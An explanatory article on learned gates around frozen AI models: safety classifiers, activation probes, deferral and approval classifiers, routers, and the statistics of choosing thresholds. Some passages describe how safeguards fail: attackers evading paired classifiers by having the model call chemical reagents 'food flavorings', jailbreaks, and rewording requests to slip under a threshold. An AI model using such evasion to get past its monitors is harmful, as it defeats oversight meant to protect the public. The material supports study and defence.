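# Learned gates that decide when an unchanged AI model may act

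## What is a gate around a frozen AI model, and what does it decide?

Many AI systems in use today combine a model that does the work, such as answering questions, writing code, reading X-rays or steering a robot, with a gate. The gate is a separate, usually much smaller component that examines each case and decides whether the model may go ahead. The model is frozen if its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, stay unchanged while engineers build and use the gate. The fallback is what happens when the gate stops a case. Another model may take over, a person may decide, the model may have to try again, or the user may get a refusal. In robotics and game-playing, the frozen model is often called a frozen policy, where a policy is a learned rule that maps what an agent observes to its next action.

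Suppose a user asks Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's chatbot model, to write code that exploits a flaw in a web server. Classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) check the request and whatever else the model reads. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, that includes memory, files and web search results, so a document the user didn't write can trigger the gate. A typical classifier gives a score between 0 (surely harmless) and 1 (surely harmful). Suppose this request scores 0.93 and the developers have set the threshold at 0.6 (both numbers are invented). The score is above the threshold, so the gate fires. The system runs the request again on Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, shows the user a notice, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. At a score of 0.2, Opus 5.5 would have answered and the user would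 have noticed nothing.

The fallback can differ within a single product. When someone tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, Anthropic's system blocks the request without switching to a second model. If a user has turned off automatic switching, the system pauses the conversation and lets them edit the message. The gate can also trigger after part of the answer has appeared on the screen.

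### What a gate reads and how developers build one

The gate computes a score s(x) for a case x and fires when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule in nearly this form for gates around Google's Gemini models. The rule is simple, but gates differ in what x contains, where s comes from, and what happens when they fire.

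A gate that reads only the request uses the least computation because it can act before the frozen model runs, but it has to predict what the answer would look like. A gate that waits for the finished answer has better evidence, but by then the model has already done the computation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an intermediate option, a classifier that rescores the answer at every token (a word or a fragment of one) and stops the output as soon as the score passes the threshold. It was paired with a second classifier that read only the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers evaded the pair by getting the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent without the request. The replacement classifier reads the request and answer together,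 and paid testers found serious vulnerabilities in it less than half as often per attempt.

A gate can also read the frozen model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. A small classifier that does this is called a probe. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for running even a small separate language model.

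When the frozen model controls a system, such as a robot, the gate may have to run at every step. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies a gate that takes as input the current state of a game or robot task and the internal representations of a "novice" policy, then chooses at each step whether the novice or an expert acts. The gate can also return control to the novice, an option most earlier work on asking for help left out.

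The traditional way to produce the gate's score is to collect thousands of labelled examples and train a classifier on them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that this classifier is never given the rules the labellers followed. It has to infer them from the labels, and it must be retrained whenever the rules change. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are reasoning models that receive the written rules along with each case, so a developer can change the gate by editing the text. They take more time and computation, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Sharma and colleagues combine the approaches by writing the rules down, having a language model generate training examples from them, and training a classifier on those examples.

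Large deployments tend to put a gate that uses little compute in front of one that uses more. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. The request passes if the score is below the lower threshold, the gate fires if it is above the upper one, and a language model with written instructions decides the cases in between. Consulting the language model on 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. In Anthropic's version for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

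### Four kinds of gate

A router chooses which of several frozen models handles a request, mostly to save money by sending easy requests to small models. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) treats the router as a layer separate from the models it selects among. The paper also covers cascades, in which a small model answers first and a larger one takes over if the answer looks poor.

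A guard model classifies requests or answers as allowed or not allowed under written rules. The classifiers around Opus 5.5 are guard models, although they seem rather like a router to the user because they fall back to a second model.

A deferral classifier predicts when the model is likely to do worse than an expert, which may be a person or a bigger model, and hands those cases to the expert. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the base model stays fixed and only the rule for deferring is learned.

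An approval classifier allows or blocks each action an agent proposes, such as a shell command, before the action runs. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code uses one in its auto mode.

| Kind of gate | What it usually reads | What it decides | Usual fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | The request, or a first model's answer | Which frozen model answers | Another model |
| Guard model | The request, the answer or both | Whether the content is allowed | A refusal or a weaker model |
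| Deferral classifier | The case, or the model's confidence or activations | Whether an expert would do better | A person or a stronger model |
| Approval classifier | The proposed action and the user's instructions | Whether the action may run | A retry, then a person |

### Measuring a gate's mistakes

Where the developer sets the threshold determines which mistakes a gate makes. In an invented example, a gate scores 1,000 requests between 0 and 1, of which 900 are harmless and 100 are harmful. The last two columns give the error rates if the developer sets the threshold at the bottom of that row's band.

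| Score | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 9 | 50 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 36 | 30 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 135 | 15 | 20% | 5% |
| 0 to 0.3 | 720 | 5 | 100% | 0% |

With the threshold at 0.6, the gate stops the 45 harmless requests in the top two bands. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it stops, is therefore 45 out of 900, or 5%. It lets through 20 of the 100 harmful requests, so its false-negative rate, or miss rate, is 20%. Many papers instead report recall, the share of harmful cases that the gate stops, which is 80% here. With the threshold raised to 0.9, the gate stops only 9 harmless requests but misses half of the harmful ones.

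No threshold removes both errors, and the choice of threshold, called the operating point, depends on which error is worse. Anthropic deliberately sets some classifiers to stop requests that are probably benign, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". The rarity of harm also matters, and neither rate measures it. If one request in 1,000 were harmful instead of one in ten, the gate with its threshold at 0.6 would stop about sixty harmless requests for every harmful one it caught.

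AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. It does not depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the table, a harmful request in the top band scores higher than 99% of the harmless ones and ties with the other 1%, which gives 0.99 + 0.01/2 = 0.995. The same calculation gives 0.97, 0.875 and 0.4 for the lower bands. Averaging the four values, weighted by the share of harmful requests in each band, gives an AUROC of 0.94.

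A gate with a high AUROC can still miss half of all harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set seven safety monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 benign chat prompts, then tested them on 647 harmful requests in three wordings, from indirect to blunt. On the indirect wording, the guard model WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 but caught 54% of the requests. A prospective user therefore learns rather little from an AUROC quoted without an operating point.

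### Why developers keep gate and model apart

An alternative to a gate is to train the model itself to refuse. Developers do both, and OpenAI describes trained-in safety and separate classifiers as layers of one defence. Users can often get around a model's training with a jailbreak, a prompt written to bypass its safeguards, and Kramár and colleagues judge current refusal training not robust enough to rely on. Sharma and colleagues ran automated tests using kinds of jailbreak held back from their classifiers' training. The model refused 14% of the attempts without classifiers and over 95% with them.

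Such figures can overstate what a gate contributes, because it helps only on requests that the model would otherwise answer. When Karne put the 647 harmful requests bluntly, the model under test, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, answered just 12 of them. A guard model named Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt versions, but the model refused nearly all of those anyway. When the requests were worded indirectly, the model answered 340, and the guard caught 26% of those. To measure the gate's contribution, a tester therefore has to check first which harmful prompts the model would refuse by itself.

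Fixed rules are the other alternative. An allowlist, a list of operations that may always run, is fast and predictable, and it is often enough for an operation that only reads a file. But it checks only the command and not the user's request, and deleting a branch of a code repository may be what the user asked for or a disaster. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also admits, of the company's own list of permissions too dangerous to carry over into auto mode, that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Auto mode uses fixed rules for the easy cases and a classifier for the rest, which seems sensible.

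The most common argument for leaving the model unchanged is cost. Soen and colleagues note that retraining a modern pretrained model can be prohibitively expensive, whereas a gate is small enough to revise often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind one classifier and then retrained it, after which biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests.

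A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool usually cannot access or modify the model inside it. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) presents CoDoC, a deferral classifier for this situation. For each training case, CoDoC needs only the tool's confidence score, the clinician's reading, and the true diagnosis, established by biopsy or later follow-up. It does not use the image, and a few hundred cases are typically enough to train it. CoDoC learns the range of scores in which clinicians do better than the tool, and defers to the clinician when a score falls in that range. The team tested it only on historic data.

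Keeping the gate separate from the model also lets a company offer one model with several levels of permission. Organisations that Anthropic has vetted for security work can use Opus 5 with fewer cybersecurity restrictions. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. If refusals were trained into the weights, each level would need its own version of the model.

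A separate gate can also be tested on its own. Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs for a month as a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the result. This let them measure how often the gate would refuse people before they put it into effect.

### What the separation costs

A gate takes time and computation on every case it examines. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Kramár and colleagues warn that monitoring everything with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost. OpenAI has spent up to 16% of total computation on safety reasoning in some launches. Developers have reduced the computation needed by using probes. The production system of Cunningham and colleagues needs 3.5% of the computation of their earlier pair of classifiers. Claude Code skips the classifier for edits inside the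 user's own project, partly to avoid delay.

False alarms affect users who did nothing wrong. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues raised refusals on Anthropic's chat traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or roughly one extra refusal per 260 requests. Falling back to a weaker model does less harm to these users than a refusal, because a weaker model's answer is better than none.

The connection between the gate and the model can fail even when the gate decides correctly. When Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype for prize money, a software error let up to 128 tokens of an answer reach participants after the classifier had flagged it.

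Finally, a gate depends on the specific model it was built for. A probe built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads that model's activations, and the same positions in another model hold different numbers. CoDoC learns how reliable one tool's confidence scores are, and a score of 0.9 may mean something different in a new version of the tool. A gate also cannot correct a case that both the frozen model and the fallback would get wrong, whatever its threshold.

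## When should a gate let the model act?

If a developer can assign a loss to a mistake and to using the fallback, they can calculate the best threshold. In the oldest version of this problem, a classifier can either answer or abstain. C. K. Chow gave the optimal rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a loss of c, which is between 0 and 1. If the classifier has probability p of being right, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so it should abstain whenever 1 − p is greater than c. The decision on one case doesn't affect the others, so choosing the smaller expected loss each time also gives the smallest expected total.

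When the penalty for not answering is c = 0.2, the classifier should answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. The gate only needs to determine whether the probability reaches 80%, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a case with an 88% chance of a right answer and a case with a 96% chance get the same decision.

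Some mistakes often do more harm than others. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states Chow's rule for any measure of loss: a model should abstain when the expected loss from answering reaches c, the loss from abstaining. The same reasoning works for a guard model. Suppose that answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, and let q be the probability that a request is harmful. Answering has an expected loss of 99q and refusing has an expected loss of 1 − q, so the gate should refuse once q exceeds 1%. Nearly all requests just above that threshold are harmless, but refusing them still minimizes the expected loss.

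### Adding a fallback

When another model or a person handles the cases that the frozen model doesn't, the gate also has to allow for this fallback's mistakes. Let p₁ be the chance that the frozen model is right about a case, p₂ the chance that the fallback is right, and c the penalty for using the fallback, measured in errors. If c = 0.05, for example, twenty uses of the fallback are as bad as one wrong answer. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best possible gate hands a case to the fallback exactly when p₂ − p₁ exceeds c.

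Suppose the model is right with probability p₁ = 0.80, the fallback is right with probability p₂ = 0.90, and the penalty for deferring is c = 0.05. Deferring is worth 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 and letting the model act is worth 0.80, so the gate should defer. If c were 0.15, deferring would be worth only 0.75 and the model should act. Chow's rule is the special case in which the fallback is always right, so p₂ = 1 and the gate defers when 1 − p₁ is greater than c.

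Those percentages may be averages over very different cases, and a gate is useful only if it can tell the cases apart. In this invented example, the same two averages come from 800 routine cases and 200 hard ones.

| Cases | Number | Model right | Fallback right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 760 | 752 |
| Hard | 200 | 40 | 148 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 900 |

If the model handles every case, it makes 200 errors, for a loss of 200. If the fallback handles every case, it makes 100 errors and using it 1,000 times adds 50, for a loss of 150. If a gate defers only the 200 hard cases, the model makes 40 errors, the fallback makes 52, and using the fallback adds 10, for a loss of 102. The gated system makes 92 errors, fewer than the fallback alone, because the model is slightly better than the fallback on routine cases.

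Some of the gate's mistakes matter more than others. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that each one increases the expected loss by the distance between p₂ − p₁ and c. Keeping a hard case adds 0.74 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.49, whereas deferring a routine one adds 0.06. A gate can therefore be wrong about many borderline cases and still be close to the best possible.

Sometimes reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases. The gate should then rank cases by p₂ − p₁ and defer the highest-ranked ones, up to that limit. Under mild assumptions, capping the share of deferred cases is equivalent to choosing some value of c, so the same theory covers both.

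### The risk-coverage curve

Many developers would struggle to put a number on the cost c. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of setting the costs for disengaging a car's autopilot. They suggest instead comparing the results each threshold would produce and choosing a threshold on that basis.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define the two quantities involved. Coverage is the share of cases that the gate lets the model answer. Risk, in the simplest version, is the error rate among those answers. As the developer makes the gate stricter, coverage falls and risk usually falls with it, and plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured points on this curve for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small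 photographs in ten classes. The classifier was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it answered everything. With a gate that used only its confidence, the results on held-out images were:

| Coverage | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|
| 97.8% | 5.7% |
| 93.2% | 3.8% |
| 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 78.6% | 0.9% |

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) formally sets out two ways to pick a point on the curve. A developer can fix the highest tolerable risk and maximise coverage, which suits a hospital with a safety standard to meet, or fix the lowest tolerable coverage and minimise risk, which suits a company with a limited number of reviewers.

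El-Yaniv and Wiener also showed that a gate can bring the risk down to zero if the labels contain no noise and the true rule is one of a finite list of candidates. The gate accepts a case only if all the candidates that fit the training data give the same answer, and the share of cases it refuses shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. For an infinite family of candidates, even one as simple as linear classifiers, they constructed data on which a gate that never errs has to refuse every case.

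A model's best possible curve comes from a gate that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. With such a gate, a model that is right 80% of the time could answer 80% of cases without error, and at 90% coverage its accuracy would be 0.80/0.90, or 89%. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) trace the gap between this ideal and real systems to noise in the labels, the limits of the model, errors in the ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and changes in the data. Someone building a gate around a frozen model can't reduce the noise or the model's limits, so most of the effort should go into the ranking.

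Calibration, a popular way to improve a model's confidence scores, does little for how they rank cases. A model is calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8, 90% of the time at 0.9, and so on. Many calibration methods stretch or compress the scores without changing their order, so a gate that accepts the top 80% of cases accepts the same ones as before. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, can reorder cases slightly. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it improved calibration but left the gap between the gate's accuracy and that of a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the ranking.

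Calibration still matters if a developer calculates the threshold directly from the cost, because that calculation treats the scores as probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If the developer instead chooses the threshold from a measured risk-coverage curve, only the order of the scores matters.

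### Training the model and the gate together

Everything so far assumes that the model is fixed. If the developer instead trains the model and the gate together, the model can specialise in the cases the gate leaves to it. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced learning to defer, a framework for training deferral classifiers.

The aim is to minimise the number of errors that the whole system makes, but a neural network can't be trained directly on an error count, because the count changes in jumps and networks learn by following smooth slopes. Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth function whose minimum should lead to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, add a "defer" output to a classifier's usual outputs. On every training example, the loss penalises the network for giving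 the correct label a low probability. On examples that the expert got right, it also penalises a low probability for "defer". The system then takes whichever output is largest.

This works because, with unlimited data, the model's probability for each label converges to the label's true probability divided by 1 + p₂, and its probability for "defer" converges to p₂ divided by 1 + p₂. With the earlier figures of 80% and 90%, the best label gets 0.8/1.9, or 42%, and "defer" gets 0.9/1.9, or 47%. The system therefore defers, which is correct when there is no penalty for asking the expert.

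A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it over all possible functions, on the true distribution of the data, gives the best possible decisions. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a multi-class version of the loss from Madras and colleagues is not consistent. When they tried it on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, the system learned never to defer. The classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so deferring always looked worse.

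Consistency is a limited guarantee. Mao, Mohri and colleagues (2023) object in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* that it assumes a network able to represent every possible function, which no real network can, and that it holds only in the limit of unlimited data, so progress towards it can be arbitrarily slow. The outputs may also be poor probability estimates even when the decisions are right. Verma and Nalisnick show in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that Mozannar and Sontag's method does not give calibrated estimates of the probability that the expert will be right.

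*Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) shows that a provably consistent loss can fail in practice. If the expert has a fixed cost, the paper's version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss adds a small reward for every label, including the wrong ones. For example, if there are 100 labels, the cost is 0.05, one label is certain to be correct and the expert is certain to be wrong, the output that minimizes the loss gives the correct label a probability of only 17.5% and each wrong label 0.8%. The correct label still ranks first, so the loss is consistent, but with limited data the network can easily confuse labels separated by such narrow margins. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, even accuracy on the training images fell as the cost rose.

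### What a frozen model loses

A frozen model can't specialise in the cases its gate gives it, which can lower the system's accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of data, in which an expert is perfect on the larger group and the classifier can only draw a straight line. If the classifier is trained by itself, it has to fit both groups with one line and separates neither properly. Training it with the gate leaves the larger group to the expert, so the line can fit the smaller group well. In 200 simulations of this kind, joint training raised the system's accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points over training the classifier separately and comparing its confidence with the expert's.

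The advantage of joint training over separate training shrinks when the model has more capacity or more data. On CIFAR-10 with 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and separate training 62.3%. With the full training set, the average difference was about one point. On a task of labelling hateful and offensive tweets, the two methods scored 92.9% and 92.4% with one simulated expert. None of these experiments used a large language model, but the pattern suggests that freezing a capable, well-trained model reduces accuracy only slightly.

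Training with these losses minimises the total number of errors, regardless of which group they affect. In the tweet experiment, the classifier alone had a false-positive rate 0.226 higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. Using a confidence-based gate to combine it with a simulated expert that was equally accurate on both groups raised the difference to 0.449. Joint training did not significantly reduce the difference.

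### Fitting a gate to a frozen model

Retraining a large language model could take weeks or months, as Mao and colleagues point out, so post-hoc methods train only the gate. Narasimhan and colleagues propose two such methods. The simpler one estimates how likely the model and the expert are each to be wrong, then applies the deferral rule directly. If the expert's price changes, the developer enters the new price without retraining anything.

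Their second method skips the separate estimates and trains a gate on labelled examples. Keeping a case incurs a penalty if the model was wrong about it, while deferring incurs a penalty equal to the expert's cost, plus 1 if the expert was wrong. With enough data, the gate's 0-to-1 score approaches the model's expected loss divided by the sum of the two expected losses. In the running example that is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.15) = 0.57, which is above 0.5, so the gate defers.

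Both methods beat joint training at most operating points on three image benchmarks, especially when the system deferred few cases. The expert in these tests had seen only some of the classes. The authors concede that a post-hoc gate depends heavily on the quality of the underlying model.

Mao and colleagues write that post-hoc approaches do not apply to a model already trained with a standard loss. This objection seems to fit Narasimhan and colleagues' experiments better than their method. The experiments started from models trained jointly with a deferral option, but the loss in their second method needs only a record of when the model and the expert were right, and they prove that it gives a sound deferral rule for any base classifier.

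The two-stage method of Mao and colleagues extends the idea to several experts. The gate treats "let the model answer" as one option, with a fixed score equal to the model's own top score, and learns a score for each expert. The guarantee is stronger than consistency because it applies to the kind of network in use and bounds the system's excess loss. With the standard logistic loss, and under some conditions on the data, the bound is the sum of two terms, one for the model's training and one for the gate's. Each term is proportional to the square root of that stage's training shortfall. Training the gate better shrinks the gate's term but not the frozen model's.

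*Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that when there is one expert and no penalty for asking, deciding when the model should act reduces to ordinary binary classification. The developer discards every training case where the model and the expert are both right or both wrong, because the gate's choice makes no difference there, and trains a classifier on the rest to predict which of the two is right. A large training set can therefore contain few useful examples if the model and the expert usually succeed and fail together.

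In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) constructed losses for two-stage deferral that are consistent, come with the numerical bounds, and, when minimised, yield a gate that makes no mistakes if one of the permitted kind exists. Earlier losses tended to have some of these properties but not all. The new losses have all three when there are two experts, counting the model itself as one, and under further assumptions when there are more.

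Soen and colleagues derive a gate by imagining the data reweighted towards the cases on which the model does well, and separately towards those on which the expert does well. The gate estimates the ratio between the two reweighted distributions at each case and defers when the ratio favours the expert. One version gives Chow's rule, while another takes the expert's performance into account.

### When the model's own confidence is enough

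The simplest gate needs no training. It defers when the model's confidence, usually the probability of its top answer, falls below a threshold. It uses no information about the fallback, yet it often performs as well as more elaborate gates. Jitkrittum and colleagues explain that a confidence gate is as good as the best possible gate if ranking cases by the model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the fallback. This holds, for example, when the fallback is equally reliable on every case.

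A gate that defers the cases where the model is least confident fails when the fallback struggles with the same cases. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right about case A and the fallback has 32%, while the figures for case B are 60% and 95%. The gate defers A first, although the fallback raises the chance of a right answer by only 2 percentage points on A, compared with 35 on B. If deferring is worthwhile only when the gain is more than 5 points, A should stay with the model and B should go to the fallback.

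To train a gate that avoids this mistake, Jitkrittum and colleagues label each training example +1 if only the fallback was right, −1 if only the model was right, and 0 otherwise. A small network learns to predict the label from the model's output probabilities, and the gate defers to the fallback when the prediction exceeds c. The fallback has to run on the training examples, but it runs only on the new cases that the gate defers, so the gate still saves computation.

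Experiments with image classifiers compared learned gates with confidence gates in three situations. In one, the fallback was a larger network that specialised in dogs. When that network had also trained on all the other images, the learned gate brought little or no benefit. As the share of other images in its training fell to a few percent, the confidence gate kept sending it images it couldn't classify, while the learned gate sent it mainly dogs. In another situation, some classes had random labels, so neither model could beat chance on them. The confidence gate wasted deferrals on those images, while the learned gate stopped deferring them.

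In the third situation, the data changed between training and use. Some classes had 500 training images and others only 50, but all were equally common in the test. The larger network did better on the rare classes, and the gate learned to defer images from those classes to it.

A learned gate can also do worse. When the dog specialist had trained on 8% of the other images, its strengths were harder to predict. The gate fitted its training examples closely but failed on new ones, even though it had only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units. If the fallback's mistakes follow no pattern that the gate can detect, the gate can do no better than assume a constant error rate, which makes it a confidence gate.

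Rabanser and Papernot suggest that before developers build an elaborate gate, they train a second model to predict when the frozen model will be wrong. If the second model can't beat the frozen model's own confidence, there is little room to improve on how that confidence ranks cases. The check is useful, but it covers only the frozen model's errors. A developer whose fallback is a specialist, or a person with particular strengths, still has to find out where the fallback does better.

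### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

A threshold that gave 1% errors on test data may give 2% in use because the test cases happened to be easier. Geifman and El-Yaniv devised a procedure that allows for this and works with any classifier. The developer sorts a set of labelled cases by the model's confidence, tries a threshold, and counts the errors among the accepted cases. The developer then uses an exact formula for the binomial distribution to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate from that count. If the limit is above the target, the next threshold is stricter, and otherwise it is looser. Each attempt adds a chance that the limit is too low, so the procedure divides the permitted probability of failure among the attempts (13 for 5,000 cases).

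On ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, the procedure guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with a probability of 99.9%, while the classifier still answered almost 60% of cases. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five guesses. Certifying a low error rate takes a lot of data. By the same formula, a developer who tests a single threshold and sees no errors needs 299 accepted cases to be 95% sure that the true error rate is below 1%.

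Conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for turning scores into guarantees, use an even simpler argument. Suppose a developer wants a guard model to miss at most 5% of harmful requests. The developer scores 99 known harmful requests and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, so that the gate fires at that score or above. If a new harmful request comes from the same source as those 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses the request only if its score lands in one of the lowest five places, which has a probability of 5%. The argument doesn't depend on how the gate computes its scores or how they are distributed.

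The 5% miss rate is an average over possible sets of 99 requests, so an unlucky set can give a threshold with a higher miss rate. It is also an average over kinds of request, so the gate may miss far more of one kind than another. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms either, so a gate with random scores would satisfy it by stopping about 95% of all requests.

Guaranteeing the error rate among accepted cases is harder than guaranteeing the miss rate. Raising a guard model's threshold can only add misses, but making a confidence gate stricter can discard more right answers than wrong ones, so the error rate among the rest may rise. According to *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026), standard conformal risk control needs a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes, and Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee covers a single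 target chosen beforehand. The paper presents a method that removes both restrictions.

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labelled examples used to set the threshold. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on cases that differed, using corrupted photographs and a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital. As the change grew more severe, the risk-coverage curve fell further below the ideal and the classifiers made wrong predictions with high confidence. An update to the frozen model can also break the assumption, even if the users and their requests stay the same. Attackers can break it deliberately by rewriting a harmful request until its score drops below the threshold. If the 99 harmful requests in the example were bluntly worded, the 5% guarantee does not cover these rewritten requests.

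## How do routers choose which frozen model answers?

A router applies the deferral rule from the previous section to a pool of language models. It sends a request to the stronger model if that model's advantage, p₂ − p₁, is worth the extra price. The router has to estimate both probabilities for each new request, usually from the request's text alone, before any model has answered.

### Training a router

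The developer first runs every model in the pool on the same set of prompts, often tens of thousands of them, and records whether each answer was right and what it cost. Collecting these records is expensive. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did it for 33 models in *LLMRouterBench*. The 20 small models took about 1,000 hours of GPU time, and the 13 large ones cost $2,772 in fees, including about $500 for grading by a language model.

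Many requests, such as one for a wedding speech, have no single right answer, so the developer can collect people's preferences instead. People see two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the router learns to predict how likely they are to prefer the stronger model's answer.

The next step is to train a predictor. Most routers first turn the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar prompts. The simplest predictor, k-nearest neighbours (kNN), finds the training prompts closest to the new one and counts how often each model got them right. Other routers train a small neural network on the embeddings, or sort the prompts into clusters and note which model does best in each.

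The router then weighs the predictions against price. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, write this as choosing the model with the highest value of (1 − λ)p̂ − λc̃. Here p̂ is the predicted chance of a right answer, c̃ is the model's price on a normalised scale, and λ is a number from 0 (only accuracy matters) to 1 (only price matters). With two models, the formula rearranges into a threshold on the gain. The stronger model gets the request when

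p̂₂ − p̂₁ > λ/(1 − λ) × (c̃₂ − c̃₁).

In an invented example, λ is 0.2 and the two prices are 0.05 and 0.65, so the threshold is 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. On the 20 training prompts most like the new request, the small model was right 11 times and the large one 17 times. The estimated gain is 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30, which is above the threshold, so the large model answers. For a second request, the counts are 18 and 19, so the gain is 0.05 and the small model answers. A third request is so hard that the counts are 2 and 3, but the gain is again 0.05, so the small model answers.

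The developer chooses λ by trying many values on prompts held back from training and comparing the accuracy and total cost of each. The router's estimates cover only the models in its records, so they can be wrong after a model is replaced.

Two early systems are still common reference points. FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou introduced in 2023, is a cascade that can pass a query up through several models. RouteLLM, which Isaac Ong and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains its router on preference data. Most early routers chose between one small and one large model, while many newer ones choose from a dozen or more.

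### Routers against one good model

Papers that introduce a router usually report that it beats earlier ones, but each tends to use its own models, prompts and test procedure. Li and colleagues tested ten routing methods under the same conditions. In one part of the benchmark, routers chose among 20 models of about 7 billion parameters each, on 15 datasets covering subjects such as mathematics, code and logic. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

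| Way of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random model for each prompt | 48.8% |
| RouterDC | 61.3% |
| The best single model for everything | 68.0% |
| GraphRouter | 70.3% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2% |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.9% |
| Avengers | 71.9% |
| The best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% |
| A correct model for each prompt whenever one exists | 91.6% |

The best router beat the best single model by about 4 percentage points, but RouterDC did almost 7 points worse than using no router. Avengers, which tied for the top score, mainly sorts prompts into clusters and needs no neural-network training. The choice of embedding model made little difference, even when Li and colleagues used one with only 22.7 million parameters.

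The last row of the table is the oracle, an imaginary router that always picks a model that will be right, if there is one. The real routers scored about 20 points lower, partly because they often failed to pick the only model that could answer. On the 410 test prompts that at most three models got right, Avengers chose one of those models 24.6% of the time.

The other part of the benchmark included price. Routers chose among 13 large models, of which GPT-5 was the most accurate on average. The best router was up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5 alone, or 31.7% cheaper at the same accuracy. Both figures use whichever router setting turned out best. A developer has to pick the setting beforehand, so real savings may be smaller. FrugalGPT and HybridLLM, another early two-model router, struggled to save money without losing accuracy. The commercial service OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than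 GPT-5, but it chose from a different, much larger pool of models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its router.

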